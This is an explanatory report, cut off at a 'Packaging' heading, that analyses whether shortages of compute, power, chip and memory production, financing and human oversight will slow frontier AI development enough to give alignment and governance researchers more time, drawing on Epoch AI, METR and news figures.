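# Will limits on computing power, energy and human oversight slow AI enough to matter for safety?

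## What is a bottleneck in AI development, and when does it matter for safety?

A bottleneck in AI development is the input whose shortage currently limits the pace, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, need specialized chips, electricity, data, money, researchers to devise the methods and people to check the results. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have increased most of these inputs very fast for several years. A shortage could matter for safety because it might give people working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and governance (the rules that bind developers) more time before dangerous systems arrive.

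### What goes into a frontier model

*Compute* means computing work, and by extension the chips that do it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That total is the model's *training compute*. *Inference compute* is what a finished model uses when it runs, whether for customers or for the company's own engineers.

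*Experiment compute*, which researchers use to test ideas before and between large training runs, gets less attention. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development, and that only a tenth of the latter went to the final training runs for released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two Chinese companies, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest covers experiments, but also generating training data and training models that were never released. Still, a chip shortage limits the search for better methods as well as the size of the next model.

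AI chips need power, and OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Lead time* is the time between deciding to build something and putting it into use. It includes the final step of installing delivered hardware. In May 2025 this took CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, about three months, though by late 2025 it took weeks.

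Developers need money for both chips and power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Data looks like a less pressing constraint. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but predicts that images, video and synthetic data (training material generated by models) will make up the shortfall.

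Researchers supply *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next several tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this lets the same chips serve about 1.6 to 2 times as much text. Similarly, a training method that reaches the old result with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

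How far more research labor can make up for missing chips depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between them. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs in use shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so adding labor without chips is like adding a second driver to the same truck, which delivers nothing extra. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes an elasticity of one and gives labor *L* and experiment compute *E* equal weight. The rate of discovery is then proportional to √(*L* × *E*), so tripling it with no more chips takes nine times the labor. If the elasticity is below one, the rate of discovery has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise while the chips stay fixed.

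AI systems now do some of this labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. For example, a model might plan, train and test its own successor. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for any process in which AI speeds up AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, watches for an earlier milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, which is an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Such a system could take over a chief scientist's job, including choosing which experiments get the scarce chips.

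METR measures AI capability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. GPT-5's success also varied by task: among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% is not its chance of success on every task. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. By November the best models had reached about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to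 Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

The last input is *human oversight*, which means people directing, reviewing and, where needed, stopping what AI systems do. For example, an engineer might read an agent's code before it goes into a training run. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, so people still have many mistakes to catch. Faster chips don't reduce the time people need for this checking. However, a company can avoid the delay by choosing to check less, an option it doesn't have when it lacks a power line.

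### How one input sets the pace

Running a model for users provides a simple example of a bottleneck. A chip must fetch the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the total time is roughly that of the slower task. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated these times for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open model Kimi K2.6 on fairly short requests. Fetching data from memory is slower with up to about 870 simultaneous users, so faster arithmetic would not help. With more users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and faster memory no longer helps.

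Relieving one bottleneck may only expose the next, and the input that limits AI development today isn't necessarily the one that will limit it in the long run. Worldwide, memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. Memory bandwidth can therefore be the constraint now, especially for long requests, while the slower-growing arithmetic capacity sets the growth rate later.

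### Three things a shortage can do

A shortage can cause a one-time delay without slowing growth afterward. For example, if chips start work one quarter after they are sold, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). If they take two quarters, Epoch AI puts the figure at about 12 million. Although that gap looks large on any given date, the longer lag means only that the world reaches 16 million three months later and stays three months behind from then on.

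A shortage can also lower the growth rate for years, and here the cost keeps mounting. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI has historically used about a hundred times more of it for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, with GPT-5 an exception, as Epoch AI notes, so a hundredfold increase is a natural unit. At a growth factor *g* per year, an *N*-fold increase takes ln *N* / ln *g* years:

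| Growth in compute | Years to 10-fold | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4x a year, after one six-month hold-up | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 3x a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2x a year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

The hold-up costs six months in every column. Growth of 2x instead of 4x doubles every wait, so the delay is as long as the original wait: a milestone six months off slips by six months, and one five years off slips by five years. Slower growth is therefore worth a great deal to someone who expects dangerous AI in the late 2030s, and rather little to someone who expects it next spring. (These are waits for compute. Capability also depends on algorithmic progress, which need not slow by the same factor.)

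Finally, a shortage can change who gets the scarce input without slowing the leaders. In March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while demand for its coding assistant surged. Yet OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025, and Anthropic rented an entire data center from its rival xAI. Smaller developers are at a disadvantage. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and a lab with less compute has a harder time running experiments, training bigger models and serving many users.

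The leading AI companies cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute forever. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of it and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would hold 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. The limited supply would slow everyone else's growth first, and then the leaders' growth too. According to the latest count in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

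### When a delay is long enough to matter

The *safety timeline* is the time left to solve alignment and governance problems before AI systems make failure very harmful. If a developer is three years away from having a model that can carry out a devastating cyberattack, and reliable safeguards against misuse will take four years, the safety timeline is three years, which is one year too short. The speed of AI progress matters because, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

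A delay matters for safety if it comes before AI systems gain dangerous capabilities and is long compared with the time that safety research, testing and lawmaking take.

How long a delay must last to matter for safety depends on the work it is meant to allow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it spent eleven weeks on the investigation behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Laws commonly take years, and nobody knows how long alignment research needs. A three-month delay in chip deliveries could therefore allow time for a careful evaluation but be too short to pass a law.

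Even a large slowdown in compute growth won't delay a dangerous capability if it starts too late. Suppose the capability needs 30 times today's training compute, with methods held fixed. If compute grows 4x a year, the capability arrives in about two and a half years. If growth drops to 2x a year after the first year, the capability arrives after 3.9 years, almost a year and a half later. If growth drops after the third year, there is no delay, because the capability has already arrived.

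The relevant date is when a developer has the capability, which may be well before customers do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes unreleased internal models as the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Rationing customers' access does not delay such models, and may free chips for them. A delay is also less useful to safety researchers than it looks if the shortage behind it holds back everyone's experiments, including theirs. But the safety workforce can grow in the meantime. OpenAI counted 77% more documented workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January.

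### The two positions

One view is that no shortage will last long, because the rewards for ending it are so large. Companies that expect AI to be worth trillions of dollars can outbid other buyers, pay suppliers to expand, spread work over several data centers and find methods that need fewer chips. *AI in 2030* examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. AI is also adding to the supply of research labor. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in that conclusion. On this view, shortages delay progress by months, and people working on safety should plan on having little time.

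The other side holds that factories, power grids and human judgement do not speed up on demand. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and compute, told Scientific American that the chipmaker TSMC cannot risk building factories that might stand partly idle, and that makers of gas turbines have seen a decade of flat demand. Past growth also drew on spare resources that can be used only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists a huge existing chip industry and vast stores of digital text. Once the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Much real work also has no answer that a program can check, so people must still judge it at human speed.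 On this view, progress slows for years, and people working on alignment and governance have more time than they would if the recent trend continued.

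## Will money remove the bottlenecks, and how fast?

The view that no shortage will last long rests on an argument about incentives:

1. When an input to AI runs short, its price rises.
2. The high price pays for new supply of that input, and for ways of doing without it.
3. The profit that companies expect from AI is far larger than the cost of relieving any one shortage, so they keep paying until it ends.
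4. Therefore no shortage lasts.

The first two steps hold for most goods. The third depends on an uncertain forecast of how much AI will earn. The conclusion that shortages won't last includes no date, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to use the delay. It would still be correct if a shortage ended after five years, but five years may be longer than the whole period that matters for safety.

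### Why the money should work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extrapolates the cost of training clusters (large groups of chips that work together on one model) to more than $1 trillion around 2030. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so a system that did even a fraction of their work would pay for such a cluster. He also thinks the economy can afford it. Total AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, far above the Apollo program's peak of 0.4%. But British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of one year's British GDP between 1841 and 1850.

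He was right about the amount of money, and if anything too cautious. He expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expects it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

The economics behind the second step has two parts. One is the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by one percent. Suppose buyers suddenly want 10% more of something at the old price, and cut their purchases by 0.4% for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1, the price has to rise by 20%, and producers deliver only 2% more. If it is 1.6, the price has to rise by only 5%, and producers deliver 8% more. The same good can have the low elasticity at first and the high one later, because in the first months producers can only run their existing plants harder, and new plants open years later.

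The other part is *induced innovation*, an idea the economist John Hicks suggested in 1932: when one input becomes expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Speculative decoding, for example, is worth more engineering effort when chips are scarce. Such savings don't necessarily end the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are plummeting but usage is rising even faster, so total spending keeps climbing (economists call this the Jevons paradox). Customers can therefore complain of a shortage for years while the supply of computing work grows very fast, and that growth matters more for safety than their complaints do.

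As for the third step, AI companies have shown how much they will pay to avoid waiting. Kim recounts in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended spending less on compute than some rivals and accused unnamed competitors of pulling "the risk dial too far". Demand for Claude then exceeded what Anthropic's chips could serve. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data center and part of a second one. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and it may include a large premium for capacity that already exists.

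### The chip shortage of 2023

The best test so far is the shortage of AI chips that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By Aschenbrenner's figures, Nvidia's data center sales rose within a year from about $14 billion a year to about $90 billion a year, but a buyer in mid-2024 might still wait a year for chips. Supply was tightest for the memory that sits beside the processor and the packaging that joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI processors, built new packaging plants, and Nvidia began to look for other ways to package its chips. By September 2025, the usual wait to buy tens of thousands of chips was about half a year, according to Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025).

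High prices brought out new supply within about two years, but this shortage was unusually easy to fix. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and a chip factory can switch from one design to another, according to Second Thoughts. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips took up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. Nvidia could get several times as many processors by taking over factory capacity used for other products, and only packaging and memory needed much new construction. But Aschenbrenner also projected that AI would need all of TSMC's current advanced capacity by about 2028.

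Whether the shortage ended is also debatable. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, describes the AI market as short of capacity ever since 2022, and in 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%. Each order from 2023 was eventually filled, but by then customers wanted more. Sales of AI computing power did surge in 2023, but they have grown more slowly since. The episode is good evidence that money can quickly redirect existing factories, but much weaker evidence that it can quickly build new ones.

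### Where the argument breaks down

The most obvious problem is that there is only one supplier. The cost of a leading chip factory, or fab, has doubled about every four years. Evans notes that this has cut the number of companies at the frontier from dozens to one, TSMC. If several companies made these chips, one that was slow to expand would lose orders to the others. TSMC's customers have nowhere else to go, so it loses much less by waiting. The third premise has a further gap, because the enormous expected profits would go to the buyers. TSMC earned $53 billion in 2025, less than half of what Apple alone earned, and it decides how much to build based on its own returns.

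Suppliers may also fear a glut, as TSMC does. A fab has to stay busy for much longer than an AI company can reliably forecast its orders. In 2024 TSMC expected its AI business to grow by 50% a year, which Aschenbrenner thought absurdly low. Edelman and Ho recall that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief that year when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the makers of large gas turbines had sold their output through 2027, with waits of up to six years. While suppliers hold back, a high bid mostly moves a buyer up the queue. Buyers can overcome suppliers' fear by paying in advance or guaranteeing purchases for many years, but then they take on the risk of a glut.

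Money does less to speed up permits. In the United States, federal environmental reviews took an average of about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. A company can hire more lawyers, but it can't legally pay for a faster decision. Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to American data centers "entirely self-made", and he is right that legislators could remove most of them. But how soon they will depends on politics, and the incentive argument gives no reason to expect legislators to act as fast as companies. Companies can get around the delay by building where approval comes faster. Edelman and Ho also expect reviews to hold up fewer projects in the current political climate.

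Finally, some things take a long time to build at any price. Extra money can pay for night shifts and duplicate equipment, but beyond that it speeds construction up very little. A new nuclear plant takes about a decade and a new fab four to five years. So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than "no shortage lasts": if suppliers are willing and permits are available, a shortage lasts about as long as it takes to build the new capacity. Demand keeps growing in the meantime, so that capacity may be too small by the time it opens.

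### Edelman and Ho's lead-time model

Edelman and Ho's forecast starts from the observation that bigger projects have longer lead times. They count from the planning of a new AI model to its release. A small developer can rent chips within days. A company that wants ten times as many must buy them, then build somewhere to put them, and at the largest scale pay for the factories that make them. Edelman and Ho give these estimates:

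| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
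| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The text gives lead times of 1–3 years for very large data centers and 2–3 years for large power plants. Between $30 million and $300 billion, the lead time rises from zero to four or five years. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each adds roughly a year.

Longer lead times alone would postpone each project without slowing growth. To get slower growth, the paper also assumes that investors proceed in steps. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. So investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the new model is in use, and look at the returns before deciding on the next step. Each wait gets longer as the steps get bigger.

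In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, by one estimate, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. If each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times, the date becomes about 2035. The delay is about five years, even though the growth amounts to less than two tenfold increases, because the longer wait applies to every later round of investment.

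A simple equation comes close to both dates. Let compute grow by a factor *g* in each round, and let a round take one year at today's scale. After *x* tenfold increases, a round takes 1 + *ax* years, where *a* is the lead time that each tenfold increase adds. Summing the rounds, the time to grow by *X* tenfold increases is

*T* = (*X* + *aX*²/2) / log₁₀ *g*

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion makes *X* equal to 1.82. With *g* at 2.2, *T* is 5.3 years with no added lead time and 10.2 years if each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time. Because of the squared term, the delay is small at first and grows quickly with scale.

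The paper contains two values for *a*. The main text gives "around a year" for every tenfold increase, while a later passage on uncertainty says the figure might plausibly be four months instead of eight, as if eight were the central estimate. The difference matters. The table below counts from mid-2025, and its last column uses threefold growth, about what OpenAI has achieved since:

| Lead time added per tenfold increase | $1 trillion reached, at 2.2x a year | $1 trillion reached, at 3x a year |
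|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2029 |
| 4 months | 2032 | 2030 |
| 8 months | 2034 | 2031 |
| 1 year | 2035 | 2032 |

Edelman and Ho apply the model to all of a lab's compute, only part of which goes to training runs. They thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total. The slowdown would affect experiments first, which would slow the search for better methods.

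They also give several reasons to doubt their own forecast. Investors might not need to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks, or laws relating compute to economic output, let them predict the returns. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, though such projects normally take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, a government could push through a national project, and robots might one day speed up construction. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction and factory workers. Overall, they were confident about the direction of their forecast but much less sure of the size.

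### What has happened since

So far, compute spending has grown faster than they assumed. They got the figure of 2.2 from OpenAI's spending, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If each tenfold increase adds a year, the equation above implies that OpenAI's compute should have about doubled in the first year, but it grew a good deal more than that.

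This is evidence against the forecast, but it isn't a clean test. Anthropic's growth rate is measured from 2023, when it spent $433 million, and at that scale lead times are short even in the model. Both companies also rent most of their compute, so they can grow quickly by taking over data centers that others began building years ago, until none are left. The long waits in the table are for new fabs and apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no single lab has yet made.

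The evidence on building times is also mixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is at or below the bottom of the range in the table. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for gigawatt sites, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Since Colossus opened in August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is more than threefold growth a year. This growth has come at the scale where Edelman and Ho expected construction to start slowing down.

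Yet there are also signs that companies can't spend money as fast as they would like. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the cut to late delivery of computing capacity by outside companies. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, and that it now expects some of the missing capacity only in the first half of 2027. Demand was strong, with revenue from its cloud business up 48%. Extra money doesn't fix this kind of delay, though this one is small, affecting part of one company's supply for a few months.

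The assumption that investors will be cautious has held up worst. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centers and chips, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Lenders pay out the largest part, for chips, in about 16 stages, but the stages depend on equipment deliveries, not on what earlier chips earned. Anthropic also spread the work over five sites with several developers so that it could build them all at once, instead of waiting out a long lead time at each site in turn.

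On this record, the five-year delay looks too long. With threefold growth, the equation puts the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2031 or 2032, two to three years later than simple extrapolation does. Even this shorter delay assumes that investors become more cautious than they were in early 2026, though by the end of that year there were signs that they might.

### Can the money last?

For now, the cloud companies are spending as if money will remove the bottlenecks. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its spending to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to more than $300 billion in 2027.

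Together, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle no longer earn enough to cover their capital spending. In their latest quarter they spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that spending would overtake operating cash in that quarter. Only Microsoft still covered its spending. Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Companies this profitable can run such a deficit for some time, but further growth now depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a data center.

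#### Revenue

Whether they keep paying depends largely on how much AI earns. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent sales extrapolated to a full year. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These totals are a little rough because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye know of hardly any technology company that has grown even 100% a year at this size.

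This is the best evidence for the third premise, but such fast growth can't go on for long. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either the growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 jump may have been a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough to be useful, similar to the effect of ChatGPT's launch.

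OpenAI's revenue growth may already have slowed. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current annualized revenue. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money. But it has had to reduce the funding round it is seeking from $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according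 to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

Two months of flat sales at OpenAI are weak evidence about the whole industry, especially since a well-received model had lifted its sales as recently as September. Anthropic, its main competitor, had just raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever. If customers are moving from one developer to the other, the total money available for chips hardly changes. Flat sales at both companies would be much stronger evidence of an industry slowdown.

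A more basic doubt about the third premise is that AI could be immensely valuable without making its developers rich. Evans expects competing models to become a low-margin commodity once the supply crunch eases, unless something in the market changes. He compares them to mobile networks, where data traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in twenty years but operators' share prices have stayed flat because other companies captured the value. Yet the operators still spend about $200 billion a year on their networks. Low profits in AI would probably stop spending from accelerating but leave a large, steady industry that keeps buying chips.

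#### Borrowing

The Bank of England estimated in its November financial stability report that cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (reported by Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The wider AI sector is borrowing more than most governments do. The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread.

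Anthropic's deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips is an example of "circular" financing. A separate company was set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed debt pays 8.5%. Google made similar promises for about $15 billion of loans to build the data centers. Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for ordinary times, and the arrangement solves the glut problem because the supplier takes on part of the customer's risk. But it would work badly in a slump, because Broadcom and other suppliers with similar deals would lose chip sales and have to honor their guarantees in the same months.

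Investors did become more cautious in the autumn, after Epoch AI's study came out. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. According to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank of England counts over $4 trillion of debt and other commitments at the big cloud companies, and some private lenders have become choosier about which data centers they fund. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little evidence that AI borrowing was crowding out other borrowers. By November the Bank thought the borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates around the world, World Journal reported in *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The first premise would then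 apply to money too, because capital would cost more as it became scarcer.

The customers seem calmer than the investors. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and not one planned to cut the AI budget. (They answered before the autumn sell-off.)

#### If spending stopped growing

A fall in investment would take a while to affect the laboratories. Builders usually finish a data center that is well under way, and Anthropic's lenders expect to be paying for new chips until the summer of 2027. A cut announced in early 2027 would therefore reduce the supply of compute mostly in 2028.

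AI computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's total triples in a year, as it did in 2025, and annual spending on chips then stays flat. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the same money would buy more each year. If nobody retires old chips, the total would grow 1.9-fold in the first flat year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Over the three years it would grow about 4.5-fold, compared with 27-fold if the tripling had continued. At the old pace, 4.5-fold growth would have taken about 16 months, so three years of flat spending would put the world roughly 20 months behind.

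A delay of that size would help with testing and some lawmaking. But it would come late, because a company whose models are close to a dangerous capability in 2027 would reach it with chips that lenders have already paid for.

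## Can chip and memory production keep up?

Borrowed money can buy computing power only if chipmakers can make the chips. So far they have. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. They did this partly by building new plants and partly by taking capacity away from phones, laptops and other products. The capacity they can take from other products is limited, and for some components it is nearly used up.

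### From silicon to AI chip

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into *logic dies*, which do the arithmetic. A packaging plant mounts the dies beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which holds the model's weights and feeds them to the dies quickly. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging plants mount them about 8 weeks before it ships.

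A shortage at any of these steps holds up the rest, because a logic die without memory is useless. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, so packaging and HBM were the bottleneck.

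#### Lithography

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that rate, ASML would sell about 70 a year to logic and memory factories combined.

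ASML had already announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2028. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more. Some customers want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers.

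#### Wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers for chips shipped in 2025.

TSMC's fear of a glut seems to have eased. It is trying to build and equip around 20 factories at once, compared with the four or five that used to be normal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It kept its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion and expects to spend more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

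Most of the new capacity arrives in 2027 and 2028. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026) gives these dates from TSMC's October investor conference:

| TSMC expansion | Start of mass production |
|---|---|
| New 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona factory | Third quarter of 2027, slightly early |
| Another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan, also 3-nanometer | 2028 |

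TSMC also expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest type, to more than double in 2027. In the meantime it is converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

Computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year, even though the capacity of the machines that print the chips grows only about 30%, because chips are improving and AI is taking a rising share of the wafers. Suppose the supply of advanced wafers grows 30% a year and each wafer yields 30% more computing power, which is roughly how fast AI chips have become more cost-effective. Computing power would then grow 1.7-fold a year. To get 2.5-fold growth, AI's share of the wafers has to rise by nearly half every year. Starting from 12% in 2025, it would reach 100% around the end of 2030. After that, computing power could grow only 1.7-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take almost nine years instead of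 five.

These numbers are approximate, and phone makers would compete to keep their wafers long before AI chips took them all. But the supply of logic wafers probably won't stop the growth of AI in the next two or three years.

#### Packaging

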